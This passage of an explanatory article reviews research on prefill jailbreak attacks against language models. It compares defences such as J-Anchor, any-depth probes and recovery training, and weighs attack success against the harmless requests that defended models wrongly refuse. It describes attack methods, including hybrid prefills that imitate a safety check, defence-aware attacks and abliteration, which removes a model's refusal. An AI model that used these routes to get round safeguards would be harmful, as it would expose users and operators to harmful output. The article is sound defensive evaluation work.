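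*J-Anchor* describes a way to restore the refusal signal. It reports that the harm and refusal signals both fade as the model processes a prefill. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal has fallen to the level seen for harmless requests, while the harm signal is still detectable. The defence measures both signals just before the prefill begins and uses them to set a target for the refusal signal. It strengthens the refusal signal whenever it falls below that target, both during the prefill and while the model writes. If neither signal is strong before the prefill, the defence does not intervene.

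The simplest defence is for the interface to reject prefills, as Anthropic's does for its newer Claude models. This completely stops the attack on that interface, but it also prevents legitimate uses of prefilling and doesn't make the model itself more resistant. To stop users from imitating the chat layout inside a message, Cao and colleagues suggest rejecting messages that contain the model's special tokens.

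### Plotting the rate against prefix length

A defence can work against short prefills and fail against longer ones. The clearest example is recovery training, which in *Any-Depth Alignment* taught models to refuse at random points within roughly the first hundred tokens of a harmful response. Gemma 2 trained this way refused about 90% of the time after a 100-token prefill, but only 47% to 61% of the time after a 500-token one, depending on the dataset. A test that stopped at 100 tokens would have missed most of this decline.

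The table gives refusal rates for the same model after a 500-token prefill.

| Defence | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Any-depth check, model writes on | 90.8% | 79.2% |
| Any-depth check, probe | 100.0% | 99.7% |

With the probe, refusal stayed close to 100% at lengths of up to 2,500 tokens on all the open models tested.

Subtracting these figures from 100% does not give attack success rates. For the first two rows, the researchers searched only the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so they would have missed a later refusal. For the probe, a "refusal" means the software stopped the response.

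The probe also had an advantage in this test. It was trained on harmful responses written by a jailbroken GPT model, and the test prefills also came from one, so it may partly have detected a writing style. *J-Anchor* provides a more independent check, using 500-token prefills from an edited Gemma model. With the probe, attack success there was 0.3% or less on Llama 3.1 8B, but between 6.9% and 8.9% on Gemma 4 E4B.

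Coalson and Hong tested prefills of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens, taken from HarmBench's standard agreeing openings. On three of their five defended models, the attack's success rate stayed at or below 5.5% and changed little with prefill length. This is good evidence about short phrases of agreement, but it doesn't show what would happen after 500 tokens.

If every prefill for a request comes from the start of the same text, the source stays constant as the length changes. A tester could also add harmless prefills of the same lengths to separate the effect of length from that of harmful content.

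### Looking at each model

Across five models and five lengths, Coalson and Hong's defence lowered the average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. But the rate was about 85% for Llama 3, which the defence did not protect, and the published average implies that the other four models averaged about 6%. Someone who relied on the overall average when deploying the defended Llama 3 would have expected about one attack in five to succeed, when more than four in five did.

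*J-Anchor* reports its main results on three models, where its defence kept the success rate of 500-token prefills to 2.5% or less. The defence was much less effective on a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, where the success rate on StrongREJECT was 11.5%, compared with 90.7% without a defence.

The separate results also help show why a defence works. As a control, *J-Anchor* applied its correction along random directions in the hidden states instead of the refusal directions. With a short prefill, this left attack success rates of 34.5% to 49.5% on three models, so the choice of direction clearly mattered there. On Gemma 4, the random correction lowered the rate from 82.7% to 0.3%, almost as far as the real one. The low rate on that model could therefore come from general disruption, so it is weak evidence that restoring refusal stopped the attack.

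### The cost in refused harmless requests

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so every test of a defence should also measure how many harmless requests the defended model refuses.

One of the first defences against prefills, tested by Xue and colleagues in 2024, was in-context learning, which means putting examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. On AdvBench with six-token prefills, examples of plain refusals lowered the attack's success rate against the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna only from 92.1% to 91.2%. Examples in which the assistant starts to agree, then writes "However" and refuses, lowered it to 16.0%. But the models then also refused many harmless requests, which is the trade-off that "no free lunch" in the paper's title refers to. Larger models were no better in this respect.

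The defence also worked less well outside AdvBench. On SorryBench, its best version lowered Vicuna's rate only from 76.4% to 70.9%. Xue and colleagues suggest that the examples help most when they resemble the request. The method is now mainly of historical interest, but the trade-off it exposed remains.

The Qwen3-8B results in *J-Anchor* show how to weigh a defence's resistance to attack against its effect on ordinary requests. One of the older defences in the comparison adds the same refusal signal to the model's hidden states on every request. The attack is a short prefill on StrongREJECT, the harmless requests come from XSTest, and the mathematics problems are school-level ones from GSM8K. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

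| Defence | Successful attacks, of 313 | Harmless requests refused, of 250 | Mathematics problems solved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 212 (67.7%) | 10 (4.0%) | 94 |
| Same refusal signal on every request | 18 (5.8%) | 82 (32.8%) | 77 |
| J-Anchor | 12 (3.8%) | 14 (5.6%) | 93 |

Attack success alone overstates how good the fixed signal is. It stops 194 of 212 successful attacks, but it also makes the model refuse 72 more harmless requests and solve 17 fewer mathematics problems. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are prefill attacks and 990 resemble those in XSTest. The fixed signal would prevent about 6 harmful answers and refuse about 285 more harmless requests. It would refuse fewer in real traffic, because few ordinary requests sound as alarming as XSTest's. The defence in the last row stops as many attacks with much less harm to ordinary use.

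A defence can make a model refuse more often without making it safer. On Gemma 4, the fixed signal raised refusals of XSTest's harmless requests from 12.0% to 80.0%, while attack success rose from 82.7% to 85.6%.

The kind of harmless request used in the test also matters. In Coalson and Hong's tests on Llama 3, recovery training lowered the success rate of prompt-based jailbreaks from 10.9% to 2.2%, but it also reduced the share of XSTest requests that the model answered from 98% to 26%. The share for ordinary instructions fell only from 98.9% to 96.8%, so a test that used only those would have shown almost no loss. The sample included only 50 XSTest requests, but a drop this large is far beyond chance. With Coalson and Hong's own method, the model still answered 92% of the XSTest requests, though they had trained it on 200 other XSTest requests, which probably helped.

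Counting refusals requires a judge, as counting successful attacks does, and the choice of judge can reverse a comparison. *J-Anchor* reports refusals of XSTest's harmless requests under two judges, the classifier WildGuard and the general language model DeepSeek-Flash.

| Model and defence | Refused, according to WildGuard | Refused, according to DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, none | 6.0% | 4.4% |
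| Qwen3.5 4B, any-depth probe | 40.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, J-Anchor | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, none | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, any-depth probe | 60.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, J-Anchor | 16.0% | 15.6% |

WildGuard's ratings suggest that the probe impairs harmless answers far more than J-Anchor does, while DeepSeek-Flash's ratings show it impairing them slightly less. The probe cuts responses off partway, and the judges may disagree because they treat unfinished answers differently. The probe also lowered Qwen3.5's score on the mathematics problems from 94% to 86%, which suggests that it interrupted some harmless answers. A person would have to read the disputed responses to decide which judge is right.

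*Any-Depth Alignment*, the original report on the probe, counts refusals in yet another way, including only the responses that the probe flagged. It gives a rate of 0.4% on XSTest for Gemma 2, although the undefended model refused 14.0% of the same requests. A user of the defended model would also get the model's own refusals, so the total refusal rate would be between 14.0% and 14.4%.

### Tests designed with the defence in mind

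Most of these results come from prefills written without the defence in mind. A real attacker may know how the defence works and target the part it depends on, much as Struppek and colleagues tailored a prefill to GPT-OSS 120B.

Cao and colleagues did run an adapted test. Their attack text imitated the start of the model's safety check but left the plan blank, so that the model would have nothing to flag as harmful. They tried it alone and combined with three prompt-based jailbreaks. They reported the share of responses that Llama Guard classified as safe, and the table shows these figures converted to attack success rates.

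| Change to the request | Without the imitation check | With it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Requests rewritten by a language model (PAIR) | 10.2% | 21.7% |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| Average | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Cao and colleagues describe the change as a 3.68% drop in safety, which is accurate but makes it sound minor. The average attack success rate doubled, and the hybrid attack, which combined the imitation with rewritten requests, succeeded more than 20% of the time. The defence still did well against the imitation alone.

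This may not have been token injection. Cao and colleagues say they added the text after the prompt, but they propose screening the user's query for special tokens as a remedy. If the text reached the model inside the user's message, the attack was prompt-based. They also didn't test a prefill on an undefended model, so we can't tell from the table how much of the attack the defence stopped.

Coalson and Hong adapted their prompt-based attacks to each defended model by rerunning the GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR searches, but they used the same standard prefills throughout. Their low success rates for prompt-based attacks are therefore more convincing than those for prefills.

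None of the attacks tested in *J-Anchor* were adapted to the defence. An adapted attack would have an obvious target in the defence's decision whether to intervene, which depends on how the model represents the request before the prefill. A prefill alone leaves that representation intact, but a hybrid attack may not. Testing the defence against hybrid attacks would show whether it still intervenes.

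Testers can report an adapted test without publishing the attack. They need only state which part of the defence they targeted, what they knew about it, how many attempts they made, and the success rate with and without the defence.

### Open-weight and hosted models

People who run an open-weight model choose the software around it, so they can leave out any defence that isn't in the parameters. They can also change the parameters, so even a defence trained into the model offers limited protection.

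| Defence | Comes with the downloaded parameters? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | Yes | Weakens with longer prefills and further fine-tuning |
| Several ways to refuse | Yes | Failed against prefills on one of five models |
| Answer-Then-Check | Yes | The user can read the hidden summary |
| Any-depth checks | No | The user can switch them off |
| Restored refusal signals | No | The user can run the model without them |
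| Examples in the prompt | No | The user can delete them |
| Ban on prefills | No | Applies only to the interface that enforces it |

Fine-tuning can remove a trained-in defence even when nobody intends it to. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the recovery-trained Gemma 2's refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. The probe, which protects a model only while it is being run, still caught more than 99% of such attacks after 1,000 steps.

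Coalson and Hong's method did better against a different kind of tampering. Blocking a single refusal pattern inside the undefended Llama 3 made it answer 92% or 93% of harmful requests, depending on how they identified the pattern. After their training, the figures were 0% and 17%. This matters for open-weight models because abliteration removes refusal in a similar way. The protection didn't extend to prefills on the same model, where most attacks succeeded.

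When Answer-Then-Check is used on a downloaded model, the user can read the summary the model writes before the check, and that summary can itself be harmful. Cao and colleagues trained a second version with rewards for safe summaries, which raised the summaries' average safety score from 0.79 to 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 1.

On a hosted model, the company controls the software and can combine several defences. The version of the any-depth check that lets the model keep writing doesn't need access to hidden states, so the researchers could test it on Claude Sonnet 4, which accepted prefills at the time. Without the check, the model refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill. With the check, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. A few harmful tokens may still reach the user before a check stops the response.

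The developer of an open-weight model should report the attack success rate with every defence outside the model switched off. For a hosted service, the relevant rate is that of the whole system as customers use it. Measuring the rate again with the outside defences off shows how much the system's protection depends on them.
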